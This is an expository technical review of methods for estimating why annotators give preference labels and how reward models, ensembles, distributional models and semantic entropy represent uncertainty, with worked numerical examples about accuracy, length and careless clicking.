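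This world is simple enough that Gelpí and colleagues could calculate what an ideal observer would conclude, and so check the system's probabilities as well as its top guess. Over ten routes, the system's probabilities correlated with the ideal observer's at 0.94 when GPT-4o supplied the likelihoods, and at about 0.55 with the weakest of seven language models. No model's probabilities correlated significantly with the ideal ones when it just answered a prompt, with or without step-by-step reasoning. Smaller models did better when ordinary code applied Bayes' rule than when they applied it themselves.

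The correlation of 0.94 is high, but the ideal observer is itself a model with built-in assumptions, such as that any restaurant is open 95% of the time. Gelpí and colleagues had no human judgments for this task. They also ran the system on *MMToM-QA*, a benchmark of questions about people searching an apartment for objects, where it answered 67.5% of the goal questions correctly, compared with 34.0% for GPT-4 alone and 74.0% for people. Those scores depend only on the chosen answer, so they don't show whether hypotheses given a 70% probability were right 70% of the time.

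In one of their examples, Alice likes Thai and Indian food, but in three of four scenes illness or a lack of options keeps her from having it. GPT-4o, when prompted directly, inferred that she likes plain food. The inverse-planning system assigned a probability of 37.1% to her actual tastes, compared with 4.7% under direct prompting, because it accounted for the fact that nearly anyone would have eaten the plain food in those circumstances. Likewise, an annotator who picks the longer of two inaccurate answers has not shown indifference to accuracy, since there was no accurate answer to pick.

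Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2025) introduced *thought tracing* in *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models*. The method keeps four hypotheses about what a person is thinking as a story unfolds. At each step, a language model extends every hypothesis to fit the latest events, then rates how likely the person's action would be if that hypothesis were true, using six options ranging from "very likely (around 90%)" to "very unlikely (below 10%)". If a few hypotheses hold most of the weight, the system draws a new set of four in proportion to the weights, which duplicates strong hypotheses and eliminates weak ones. If the four become too similar, it paraphrases them. Finally, the language model writes a weighted summary for each step.

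Kim and colleagues scored thought tracing by its accuracy on four question-answering benchmarks, which do not test the weights themselves. It raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 59.5% to 76.0% on a test of true and false beliefs. The MMToM-QA results are less encouraging for inferring reasons. Thought tracing improved answers about what people believed, but it lowered all four language models' accuracy on questions about what people were trying to achieve, from 39.8% to 37.8% for GPT-4o and from 42.9% to 27.6% for Llama 3.3. The difference may arise because the hypotheses mostly concern beliefs. Adding step-by-step reasoning when answering reversed the loss for three of the four models.

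*AutoToM* also chooses which hidden variables to reason about. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, describe a florist who saw fresh roses before a monkey damaged them. The system's first model leaves out what she did next, and gives an even chance that she believes the roses are fresh. Its revised model includes the fact that she started arranging them, which is informative. To decide whether a revision is worthwhile, the system calculates

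utility = −(entropy of the answer) − (cost of extra variables).

AutoToM adds variables or earlier events to a model until the model's utility is high enough or no addition improves it. Within each model, it removes hypotheses that look unlikely. Zhang and colleagues found that skipping this step used 53% more text without changing accuracy much. AutoToM answered 80.9% of questions correctly across five benchmarks, compared with 63.4% for GPT-4o alone.

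Rewarding low entropy makes sense when the story reveals a definite answer, but it is risky for labels, where two reasons may be equally likely. If the language model's estimates contain some noise, a system that tries several models and keeps the most decisive one will tend to pick a model that favors one reason by chance. The effect is mild at the settings in the florist example, where a probability of about 64% for one answer would be enough to stop the search. But a benchmark that scores only the top answer would not reveal the problem. The later, published version of *AutoToM* does examine probabilities, and reports "human-like confidence estimates". Such estimates are useful if the aim is to reason as people do, but they don't establish that the probabilities are right, because people can be confidently wrong about each other's motives.

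### When the explanation is only a means

*Cycles of Thought* weighs explanations for a different purpose. Becker and Soatto (2024), in *Cycles of Thought*, want to know how confident a language model should be in its answer to a multiple-choice question. They sample several explanations, five in the main experiments, and ask the model how plausible each one is, meaning how well it follows from the question. They then let each explanation vote on the answer:

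confidence in answer = Σ (weight of explanation × probability of answer given explanation),

where the weights are the plausibility ratings, scaled to sum to 1. The probability that a language model will write an explanation is a poor substitute for these ratings. Becker and Soatto found that explanations for right and wrong answers were hard to tell apart by that measure, while low plausibility ratings did pick out some of the explanations for wrong answers.

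Becker and Soatto tested the method on five sets of questions, including medicine and law. Their main measure was the chance that a correct answer gets higher confidence than an incorrect one, for which guessing scores 0.5. With GPT-4 Turbo, the method scored 0.859 on average, compared with 0.801 for the best alternative. It did not improve expected calibration error, where lower is better. The error was 0.139 with GPT-4 Turbo, against 0.137 for the best alternative, and 0.189 with GPT-3.5 Turbo, against 0.150. Becker and Soatto object that calibration error also reflects whether the test questions resemble earlier ones. That's a fair point about the measure, but it leaves no evidence that answers the method gives 70% confidence are correct about 70% of the time.

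Weighting the explanations by plausibility improved the result only slightly. GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged about 0.805 on the main measure with all explanations weighted equally, and about 0.811 with the plausibility weights. Most of the benefit came from averaging the answer probabilities under several explanations.

The calculation has to change if the goal is to find the explanation. Summing over explanations discards their individual weights, and very different weights can produce the same confidence in an answer, just as two models with opposite views of the code reviewer made the same forecast. One can check the sum against an answer key, but not the weights. For a label, one would keep the terms separate. Because the label is already known, the probability of the answer given the explanation becomes the likelihood in Bayes' rule, and the explanation's weight becomes its prior.

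Becker and Soatto's plausibility rating would make a poor prior over an annotator's reasons. It measures whether an explanation follows from the text of the question. Nothing in a question about tax law implies that the annotator was bored, so careless clicking would get almost no weight, however common it was. A suitable prior would have to come from evidence about annotators. Becker and Soatto also point out that better explanations may exist that the model never sampled.

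### A reason that is not on the list

Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the listed reasons, so a missing reason gets none and the others share what it should have had. In the running example, the annotator chooses the response that is both longer and more accurate. If we remove length from the list and rescale the priors for accuracy and careless clicking to 71% and 29%, the posterior for accuracy rises from 55% to 82%. The entropy over reasons falls from 1.37 bits to 0.68, so the model's measured uncertainty halves even though the model has less information about the possible reasons.

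This is hard to detect from the label, because the full list predicted it with a probability of 82% and the shorter list with 79%. The predictions differ much more on a discriminating pair, where the longer response is the inaccurate one. The shorter list gives an 83% chance that the annotator will choose the accurate response, while the full list gives 59%.

Suppose the annotator was judging by length all along, and chooses the longer, inaccurate response on two such pairs in a row.

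| Choices observed | Full list: accuracy / length / careless | Without length: accuracy / careless |
|---|---|---|
| Longer and accurate | 55% / 33% / 12% | 82% / 18% |
| Then longer but inaccurate | 13% / 72% / 15% | 47% / 53% |
| Then longer but inaccurate again | 2% / 88% / 10% | 15% / 85% |

The model quickly finds the right reason when given the full list, but with the shorter list it assigns more and more probability to random clicking, even though the annotator is very consistent. More labels of this kind strengthen the mistake, because random clicking explains them better than any other reason on the shorter list. Developers who trusted that conclusion might discard the annotator's labels. They could detect the problem by collecting discriminating pairs and checking the model's predictions, which can never give more than a 50% chance to a choice that this annotator makes 90% of the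 time.

One remedy for an incomplete list is to add "some other reason" to it. This entry needs a likelihood, but it's hard to say how an unknown reason would affect people's choices. If the modeller assigns 50% to each option in every pair, the entry makes the same predictions as careless clicking, so no label can distinguish the two. The entry is still worth including because it keeps the listed reasons from getting all the probability, but how much probability it gets reflects the modeller's guess about how complete the list is.

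The list-building methods help somewhat with that guess. The explanations that matched none of Movva and colleagues' features roughly indicate what their list lacks, although some were probably too brief or too inaccurate to match anything. Findeis and colleagues warn that grouping proposals into too few clusters can leave good principles untested. Gelpí and colleagues warn that language models may propose stereotyped hypotheses, and that changing the set of hypotheses can drastically change the conclusions.

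A method can also drop a reason after listing it. When thought tracing draws four new hypotheses in proportion to their weights, one with a weight of 12% has about a 60% chance of not being drawn. In most stories, this saves effort on a poor hypothesis. But in a set of labels where the pairs that distinguish between reasons come late, it could eliminate the right reason before the evidence for it arrives.

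### One reason under several names

A list can also be too long. Gelpí and colleagues gave each of their 20 hypotheses the same prior, which makes the result depend on how the hypotheses are worded. If accuracy, length and careless clicking start out equally likely, the first label leaves accuracy and length with 39% each. If a language model instead lists length three times, as "longer", "more text" and "says more", and all five entries get equal priors, the same label leaves the three versions of length with 66% in total and accuracy with 22%. Entropy also rises, from 1.54 bits to 2.29, although the model is no less certain about which of the three reasons explains the label.

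Keeping the total prior for each reason fixed solves this but leaves another problem. With the original priors, accuracy has a posterior of 55%. If the list splits accuracy equally into "fewer errors", "better sources" and "more precise", each gets about 18%, and length leads with 33%. Anyone who reports only the top entry will then give the wrong reason. The natural solution is to group candidates by meaning before comparing them, which works well for paraphrases.

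Adding the probabilities of several reasons together works less well when the reasons are related but distinct. In the restaurant study, "chooses at random", "depends on plans after lunch" and "not picky, takes the convenient option" all fitted a person who walked up to an open Japanese restaurant and turned back. Gelpí and colleagues added the probabilities of these reasons together to score the system, which is reasonable for a person with no strong preference. But developers might need to respond differently to an annotator who picks labels at random than to one who picks whichever label is convenient.

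Annotators may also have more than one reason. Applying Bayes' rule to a simple list assumes that exactly one entry is true, so caring about both accuracy and length must be a separate entry. There are 15 possible combinations when four features are active on a pair, and more than four billion with all 32 of Movva and colleagues' features. Wojtowicz and colleagues fit weights instead, which handles combinations easily. They estimate only one best set of weights for each person, but one could put a probability distribution over the weights rather than over single reasons.

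### Likelihoods that do not fit together

Every system in this family uses a language model to estimate how likely a choice is under a given reason. These estimates may not follow the rules of probability. If asked about each choice separately, a model might give an annotator who values accuracy a 90% chance of choosing A and a 30% chance of choosing B. Gelpí and colleagues rescale the probabilities of the possible actions so that they sum to 1, which would turn the 90% into 75%. Rescaling makes the numbers consistent, but it doesn't show that 75% is more accurate than 90%.

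Kim and colleagues found that their six verbal options gave better and more stable results than probabilities taken directly from the language model. The options are less precise, however, because two reasons that deserve 85% and 95% may get the same rating, while two nearly equal reasons may fall on either side of a boundary and get different ratings. Zhang and colleagues report that AutoToM's likelihoods can be inaccurate when several hypotheses are similar. Reasons for labels are often similar, and in those cases the ratio of their likelihoods decides the result.

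Small errors of this kind compound. On pairs like the first one in the running example, the odds of accuracy to length should stay at five to three no matter how many labels arrive. Suppose the language model rates the label at 90% under accuracy and 80% under length, perhaps because accuracy sounds like a better reason. Each label then multiplies the odds by 9/8. After ten labels, the odds are more than five to one in favour of accuracy, and the model appears to have learned from labels that carry no information about which reason is right.

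A system can also count the same label twice. Thought tracing shows the language model the person's action when asking for hypotheses, so the proposals already favour explanations of that action. It then weights the hypotheses by how well they explain the same action. An exact method would correct for how the hypotheses were proposed, but Kim and colleagues omit the correction because most commercial language models do not provide the probabilities it requires. In the running example, one label should lower the probability of careless clicking from 20% to 12%. If a system drew its candidates from that posterior and then weighted them by the same label again, the probability would fall to 7%.

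## Ensembles and reward models that output distributions

An *ensemble* is a group of reward models trained on the same labels, and its uncertainty is how much their predictions differ. Unlike the systems above, it doesn't need a written list of reasons. If either accuracy or length could explain the labels, some members may come to rely on accuracy and others on length. Their disagreement would then reveal the ambiguity even if nobody had thought of it in advance.

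### Reading an ensemble

The simplest way to build an ensemble is to train the same network several times from different random starting points. This takes a lot of computation with large language models, so *RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of methods, describes designs that need less. Several small networks, called heads, can share one language model that is not trained further. Each member of the ensemble can instead have its own small set of adjustments to the language model (a *LoRA adapter*). A single network can also act as an ensemble if random parts of it are switched off on each run.

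If r_k(A) is member k's score for response A, and r̄(A) is the average over K members, the usual measure of uncertainty is the variance

s²(A) = Σ (r_k(A) − r̄(A))² / (K − 1),

or its square root, the standard deviation. This number can mislead, because the Bradley–Terry formula depends only on score gaps. Suppose one member gives A and B scores of 3 and 1, and another gives them 13 and 11. Both predict an 88% chance that a person will choose A, so they agree completely about the label, yet the standard deviation of A's score is 7. The usual remedy is a training penalty that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero. According to *RewardUQ*, practitioners often overlook it.

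Comparing probabilities instead of scores avoids the problem. Let p_k be member k's probability that a person will choose A, and p̄ the average of these probabilities. Then

H(p̄) = average of H(p_k) + disagreement.

The left side is the total entropy. The disagreement term is the mutual information from the first section, with ensemble members in place of reasons. It measures how much one would learn about the label by finding out which member is right.

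Suppose three ensemble members have learned from pairs in which one response was both longer and more accurate. One relies on accuracy, one on length, and the third on a coincidence in the data, such as a greeting that opened most of the chosen responses. The table gives each member's probability that a person will choose the more accurate response, first for a pair like those in training and then for a discriminating pair, where the accurate response is shorter and neither response has the greeting.

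| Pair | Accuracy member | Length member | Greeting member | Total entropy | Average member entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.47 bits | 0.47 bits | 0 |
| Discriminating | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.00 bits | 0.65 bits | 0.35 bits |

On the familiar pair, all of the uncertainty looks like noise in human choices, even though the three members have learned entirely different reasons for the label. An ensemble can reveal differing reasons only on discriminating pairs. But these pairs don't need labels, so developers can run the members over many unlabelled pairs and look for disagreement.

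An ensemble's members count equally, whatever the evidence for each, so the share of members that learned a reason is not the probability that the human gave the label for that reason. If eight out of ten members had learned to reward length, that might only mean that length was easy for the network to learn.

### What makes members differ

Training ensemble members from random starting points does not reliably produce one member per reason. Suppose a reward model has two weights, one for accuracy and one for length, and in every training pair the more accurate response is also longer by the same amount. The labels then determine the sum of the weights but not how it is split between them. Training doesn't change the difference between the weights from its random starting value, and that difference decides the prediction on a discriminating pair, where the more accurate response is shorter.

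Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, derives the resulting variance for linear models fitted by least squares:

variance of predictions = α² × ‖part of the new input that the training data never covered‖²,

where α is the spread of the initial weights. In the two-weight example, take a new pair whose accurate response is one unit more accurate and one unit shorter. If α is 0.1, about two thirds of the members will put the chance of the accurate response between 46% and 54%. If α is 2, that range widens to between 6% and 94%. The labels are the same in both cases, so a developer could get almost any amount of disagreement by changing a technical setting. With a small α there are no specialists at all, because every member gives about half the credit to accuracy and half to length.

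Young also examines the opposite case, in which training determines a single best prediction. A hidden coin decides the labels in one region of the data but has no effect in another, and the learner sees examples only from the region where it has no effect. Networks trained on many such problems, with a new coin toss for each, learn that 50% is the best forecast for the region they have no examples from. In an experiment with ensembles of eight small networks, disagreement fell from 0.33 bits early in training to 0.0005 at the end, while the true uncertainty due to the coin stayed at 0.53. The networks agreed because each had learned the 50% forecast. Large reward models fall somewhere between these extremes, so we can't tell from either result how much a particular ensemble will disagree. But neither formula includes the true uncertainty, which is a good reason not to treat disagreement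 as an estimate of it.

The hidden coin behaves like a reason that matters only on discriminating pairs. No amount of the usual data can determine its value, but a single observation from the informative region can if there is no label noise. A few such observations mixed into the usual data may not be enough. If one comparison in 10,000 comes from the informative region and its label matches the coin 90% of the time, Young's bound implies that at least a quarter of the uncertainty will remain, on average, after 7,800 labels.

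### Errors that members share

Members can also agree because they all make the same mistake. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how much this depends on what the members have in common. Reward models usually start from a language model already *pretrained* on a large body of text. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five copies of the language model T5 at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and then trained each copy five times on the labels, which gave them 25 reward models for each size and task.

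On new pairs similar to the training data, the 25 reward models were about equally accurate. At the largest size, 3 billion parameters, their accuracy on a summarisation task averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 candidate outputs, they chose differently more than half the time. Models from the same run gave each other's top choices higher scores than models from other runs did, so starting from the same pretrained model had led them to make some of the same errors.

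Ensembles of five reward models picked better summaries than single models did, especially when the members came from different pretraining runs. A larger reward model compared the chosen summaries with ordinary outputs. It scored the chosen summary higher 90% of the time for ensembles from different pretraining runs, 87.3% for ensembles from a shared run, and 85.3% for single models.

Even ensembles of reward models from different pretraining runs shared errors when Eisenstein and colleagues used them to train language models. The share of a chatbot's answers formatted as lists rose to about 50%, compared with 8% in the preference data, and summaries doubled in length. When the training rewarded factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. The ensemble members all scored these changes as improvements.

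In the preference data, lists were about equally common among chosen and rejected answers, and chosen summaries were only slightly longer than rejected ones. Anyone who treated agreement among the ensemble members as confidence about the reason for a label would have concluded that annotators wanted lists and very long summaries. The agreement was weak evidence because the members had similar training and extended the same weak patterns in the same direction.

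Those reward models were small by today's standards, but members of later ensembles often share even more. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten members share one frozen copy of the language model Gemma-2B, and each has only 2,048 weights of its own. If the shared model does not represent a difference between two responses, no member can use that difference.

*RewardUQ* compared four designs on language models of up to 32 billion parameters. No design was best in every case, and the choice and size of the starting model mattered most. Heads on a frozen model worked much better if that model had already been trained as a reward model, here on about 26 million preference pairs. Starting from a reward model therefore makes sense for predicting labels, but it has a drawback for finding reasons, because every ensemble member inherits whatever the starting model learned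 to reward. Calibration error was below 0.1 for the designs and models it examined, but this measured the calibration of predicted labels, not the reasons behind them.

Adding more members of the same kind to an ensemble helps little. In *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026), five heads with different settings revealed a text classifier's uncertainty better than fifteen with the same settings.

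### Sending uncertain pairs to a stronger judge

Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers, but that far from the training data all members can make the same mistakes. One solution is to measure the distance from the training data directly. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) does this with a single model that reads both responses and predicts the gap between their scores. Predicting the gap also avoids the arbitrary constant in the scores. The model's last layer gives a higher uncertainty estimate the less a pair resembles the training pairs. When the estimate passes a threshold, the system sends the pair to DeepSeek-R1, a slower model that reasons before judging.

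| Benchmark | No pairs sent | Uncertain pairs sent | Same number sent at random | All pairs sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (42.5% sent) | 87.3% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench (44.1% sent) | 68.0% | 81.9% | 77.1% | 88.1% |

Each figure is the share of pairs on which the system picked the response that the benchmark counts as better. RM-Bench includes differences in style meant to mislead reward models, so the large gain there is encouraging for anyone worried that length or formatting sways them.

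Still, the stronger judge applies its own standards. If it picks the accurate response in a discriminating pair, the developers get a good verdict but learn nothing about whether the original annotators judged by accuracy. Familiar pairs will mostly stay with the cheaper model, no matter how uncertain the reasons behind their labels are.

### Learning a spread of scores

An ensemble's disagreement comes from how its members were trained, whereas a distributional reward model learns a spread of scores from inconsistencies in the labels. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) starts from *hidden context*, its term for anything that affects a label but is missing from the model's input. This includes the annotator's identity, their instructions, and random lapses, so the reason for a label is usually hidden context too.

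Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most of these users prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students, while a minority need the information badly. The paper proves that an ordinary reward model, given comparisons between all the options, ranks them by how often each would win, a voting rule known as the Borda count. The chatbot therefore learns to mention the grant less, and the reward model's single score doesn't show that users disagreed for a reason.

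Distributional preference learning gives each response a range of scores. In one version, the range is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, both of which the model learns, and

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version assigns probabilities to a fixed set of evenly spaced scores. To summarise a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues calculate

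r² = variance of the mean scores / (variance of the mean scores + average variance within responses).

A lower r² means that hidden context accounts for more of the variation. Unlike epistemic uncertainty, this spread can remain after unlimited data.

In a simulation, a hidden coin toss affected the value of only those options above 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the model correctly gave those options wide ranges. Siththaranjan and colleagues then used real comparisons in which some annotators were told to pick the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The model received no information about which instructions applied to which label.

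| Training data | r², normal version | r², fixed-scores version |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness labels | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both together | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Mixing the instructions lowered r² in both versions, so the method detected that something was missing but could not identify what. An r² is also hard to interpret on its own, because 0.53 came from mixed instructions in one version and from a single set in the other.

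A developer can still use the spread to avoid contested answers without knowing why people contest them. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the models on prompts written to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model, trained on both kinds of labels, preferred the harmful answer 25.1% of the time. The fixed-scores version did so 13.4% of the time when the researchers judged each answer by the bottom 1% of its score distribution.

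Distributional preference learning draws the scores of the two responses independently, although one annotator with one reason judges both. Suppose half the annotators like length and score two long answers at 10 and 9, while the other half score them at 2 and 1. Everyone prefers the first answer, but a model that had learned these ranges would predict that this answer wins only 75% of the time. Training on labels for this pair therefore pushes the model to narrow the ranges, which hides the annotators' disagreement about length. The members of an ensemble can disagree about a discriminating pair that nobody has labelled, whereas distributional preference learning needs conflicting labels to learn from.

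Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, add a similar spread to the Bradley–Terry formula:

The probability that A is preferred to B is the average of σ(z), where z is drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ_A − μ_B and variance σ_A² + σ_B².

Here σ(z) is the logistic curve, and σ_A and σ_B are standard deviations. If the means differ by 2 and there is no spread, the prediction is 88%. If z instead has a standard deviation of 2, the prediction falls to about 78%. A model with no spread and a gap of 1.25 would also predict 78%, so a single pair cannot show whether people hold strong opposing views or share a weak preference. Only the pattern across many pairs can distinguish these cases.

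A spread of 1 means little if typical scores differ by 10, and a lot if they differ by 0.5. Sun and colleagues therefore measure a response's uncertainty by how much its range overlaps with the ranges of other responses, on average. For two responses, the overlap is

√(2σ_A σ_B / (σ_A² + σ_B²)) × exp(−(μ_A − μ_B)² / (4(σ_A² + σ_B²))),

which is 1 for identical ranges and close to 0 for distant ones. This has a side effect. A response that is clearly mediocre can overlap with many others, and so look uncertain, even if everyone agrees about it.

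The system scored 84.2% on RewardBench as a reward model, almost matching the 84.8% of an ensemble of five while using about a fifth of the compute. Sun and colleagues then used it to train a chatbot, subtracting a penalty for uncertainty from each score. At its best, the chatbot beat GPT-4o in 54.7% of comparisons judged by GPT-4o mini. Chatbots trained with the standard reward model and the best ensemble reached 49.1% and 50.3%. The chatbot also kept improving for longer, peaking at step 960 instead of 640.

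Sun and colleagues also reversed a growing share of the training labels. The model's uncertainty rose until half the labels were reversed and then fell, as a measure of inconsistency in labels should. The ensemble's uncertainty did not follow this pattern. The pattern also means that the model can be confident when most of the labels are reversed and so mean the opposite of what a developer would assume.

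### Ignorance about people and disagreement among them

The ambiguity that Baan and colleagues found in an even forecast also arises when a language model acts as a judge in place of annotators. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, separates people's disagreement from the judge's ignorance by combining the judge's prediction with whatever labels already exist. Let p be the unknown proportions in which a pool of people would give each label. Lail represents beliefs about p with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of proportions, whose parameters are

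α = λ × (proportions the judge predicts) + (counts of labels collected so far).

The number λ is the trust in the judge, expressed as the number of labels its prediction is worth. A regression estimates it from features of the item, such as how closely it resembles items that people have already labelled. If m is the vector α divided by its total, α₀, the entropy of the next label splits into

H(m) = E[H(p)] + I.

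The expected entropy E[H(p)] is disagreement among people. The mutual information I is ignorance about them, which more labels would reduce. The first term needs no simulation, because in natural units it equals

E[H(p)] = ψ(α₀ + 1) − Σ m_j ψ(α_j + 1),

where ψ is the digamma function, available in any statistics package. Suppose there are two possible labels, the judge predicts an even split, and λ is 2. The total entropy is 1 bit, of which 0.72 is expected disagreement and 0.28 is ignorance. After twenty labels that split ten and ten, the total is still 1 bit, but ignorance has fallen to 0.03. A system that looked only at the total would keep asking for labels it no longer needed.

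Lail tested the split on 500 three-sided dice, so the right answers were known. The judge, a version of GPT-5.6, read a description of each die, which ranged from uninformative to very detailed, and predicted the results of 100 rolls. Between zero and ten actual rolls served as labels. Estimated ignorance had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the actual error and 0.08 with the die's true randomness. Estimated disagreement had a correlation of 0.45 with the true randomness and −0.12 with the error. Each estimate therefore correlated mainly with its own target, but total entropy also had a correlation of 0.57 with the error, and the regression was given an advantage, namely how informative each description was. The judge's stated confidence was no substitute for these estimates, since it averaged 91 out of 100 for dice with no useful description and 15 for dice with the most detailed descriptions,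 where the predictions were almost perfect.

The second test used *ChaosNLI*, a set of 3,113 sentence pairs for which 100 people each judged whether one sentence follows from the other. Lail measured error as the sum of the absolute differences between predicted and actual proportions, and compared rules for choosing which tenth of the items should get more labels. Choosing by ignorance removed 15.0 units of error, while choosing by total entropy removed 8.2, about the same as choosing at random. But choosing the items with the fewest labels removed 14.3. The regression had assigned nearly every prediction the same weight, equivalent to about five labels, so the ignorance scores depended mostly on the label counts. Lail's planned main comparison, which used a related score, was inconclusive.

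If all 100 people give the same label, both disagreement and ignorance will be close to zero, even if half of them chose it for one reason and half for another.

### What these methods would need to measure reasons

Even an ensemble that matches the labels exactly may not show why annotators gave them. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) build ensembles in which the share of members preferring a response matches the share of annotators who prefer it. They point out that infinitely many mixtures of preferences can produce the same shares. Suppose two pairs each contain an accurate response and a longer one, and annotators split evenly on both pairs. Half of the annotators might always go by accuracy and the other half by length. Or half might go by accuracy on the first pair and length on the second, while the other half do the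 reverse. A two-member ensemble could reproduce either population perfectly. Records of which annotator gave which label would distinguish the two populations, but Halpern and colleagues designed their method for data without such records.

The other methods would need different changes.

| Method | What it measures about labels | What it would need to measure reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | How far members' predictions of a label differ | Members that each rely on a known reason, weighted by the evidence |
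| Routing to a judge | How unlike the training data a pair is | A judge that estimates the annotator's reason instead of picking the better response |
| Distributional preference learning | The spread of scores that best explains conflicting labels | One hidden reason that sets the scores of both responses together |
| Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model | How much a response's range of scores overlaps with others | A separate range of scores under each reason |
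| Lail's Dirichlet model | How well the labels collected so far establish the pool's proportions | Counts of reasons in place of counts of labels |

Lail's formulas would work just as well if the categories were accuracy, length and careless clicking. But if no reasons were recorded, there would be nothing to count and no data for estimating how far to trust the judge, so the result would depend entirely on the judge's prediction and an arbitrary value of λ.

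Building members around different features is more practical. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) trains several heads to fit the same labels but disagree on unlabelled examples from the setting where developers will use the model. Developers then use a few new labels to choose which head to keep. The paper describes training the heads this way as learning "different possible meanings of labels", which is close to producing a list of candidate reasons. For preference data, the unlabelled examples would have to include discriminating pairs, since the heads cannot differ on familiar pairs and still fit the labels.

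One could give each head a weight and update the weights with Bayes' rule, instead of keeping a single head. If the accuracy, length and greeting heads from the first table start with equal weights, and the annotator chooses the longer, inaccurate response on the discriminating pair, the weights become 7%, 60% and 33%. These are probabilities of reasons, provided that each head represents a reason.

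Training heads to differ can make one of them rely on a feature no annotator noticed, so developers would need to check what each head responds to, for example by adding filler to a response and seeing which heads' scores rise. Like the list-building methods, heads that read only the question and the answers would miss reasons specific to the annotator, such as a false belief about a citation.

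## Semantic entropy over reasons and reasoning steps

A single language model can also produce a spread of reasons without extra heads or training. Researchers can ask it repeatedly why a person might have chosen response A and measure how much its replies differ. Counting each wording as a separate reason would exaggerate the uncertainty. *Semantic entropy* avoids this by grouping the replies by meaning before measuring their spread.

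### From answers to reasons

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced the method for factual questions. It has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question from one language model.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, and calculate the entropy over the groups.

With s for an answer and c for a group,

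p(c) = Σ p(s), summed over the answers in group c,

semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) log p(c), summed over the groups.

In their example, a model asked for the capital of France gives 50% probability to "Paris", 40% to "It's Paris" and 10% to "London". The entropy is 1.36 bits if these are treated as three separate answers. Grouping the first two because they mean the same thing lowers it to 0.47 bits, which better describes a model that is fairly sure of Paris.

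Two answers belong in the same group if each *entails* the other, meaning that a reader who knows the question could infer either one from the other. A smaller language model tests for entailment. When Kuhn and colleagues checked it against 300 answers they had labelled by hand, its accuracy was 92.7% on one set of questions and 95.5% on another. Semantic entropy was better than the alternatives they tried at predicting which answers were right, often with fewer than 20 samples. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) uses a simpler version that replaces each group's probability with its share of the samples.

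Adapting the method to reasons means fixing the label and sampling explanations of it. For the pair in which response A is both longer and more accurate, if a model is asked ten times which response the annotator will choose and picks A every time, the entropy over labels is zero. Some systems check only whether the answers agree. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Reasoning under Limited Supervision* (2026) presents *Semi-CoT*, a training method that accepts a model's reasoning as training material when the sampled answers agree closely enough, even though matching answers can come from completely different reasoning.

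Now tell the model that the annotator chose A, and ask it ten times for the reason.

| Proposed reason | Samples |
|---|---|
| A has fewer errors | 5 |
| A cites its sources | 3 |
| A is longer | 2 |

The entropy over these groups is 1.49 bits, close to the maximum for three groups. But somebody could reasonably merge the first two reasons into "A is more trustworthy", which would leave groups of eight and two and lower the entropy to 0.72 bits. The model and samples are the same, so about half of the measured uncertainty came from deciding which reasons count as the same.

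The shares in the table are also not posterior probabilities, because they show how often a model writes each reason, which depends partly on settings such as *temperature*. Temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the most likely words. If each reason were a single word, halving the temperature would square the three probabilities and rescale them. The entropy would fall from 1.49 bits to 1.23, although nobody had learned anything about the annotator.

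Careless clicking is missing from the table because a model asked why A is better will tend to describe A rather than the annotator. Even if a model proposed careless clicking 12% of the time, matching its posterior probability, 28% of sets of ten samples would omit it. Drawing more samples would fix this, but it would not fix a model that hardly ever proposes careless clicking. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) classifies semantic entropy as aleatoric uncertainty under one given model. The calculation assumes that the model represents annotators correctly and measures the variation within that representation.

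### What counts as the same reason

Mutual entailment works well for questions about capitals because different answers, such as Paris and London, exclude each other. But an annotator can have two reasons at once. If a model is certain that both accuracy and length mattered, half of its samples might mention only accuracy and the other half only length, which would give an entropy of 1 bit instead of 0.

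Reasons also differ in how general they are. "A is accurate and well sourced" entails "A is accurate", but the reverse does not hold, so a rule that requires entailment in both directions separates them. It also separates "A is accurate" from "A gets the date of the treaty right". Entropy therefore rises when a model's explanations vary in detail.

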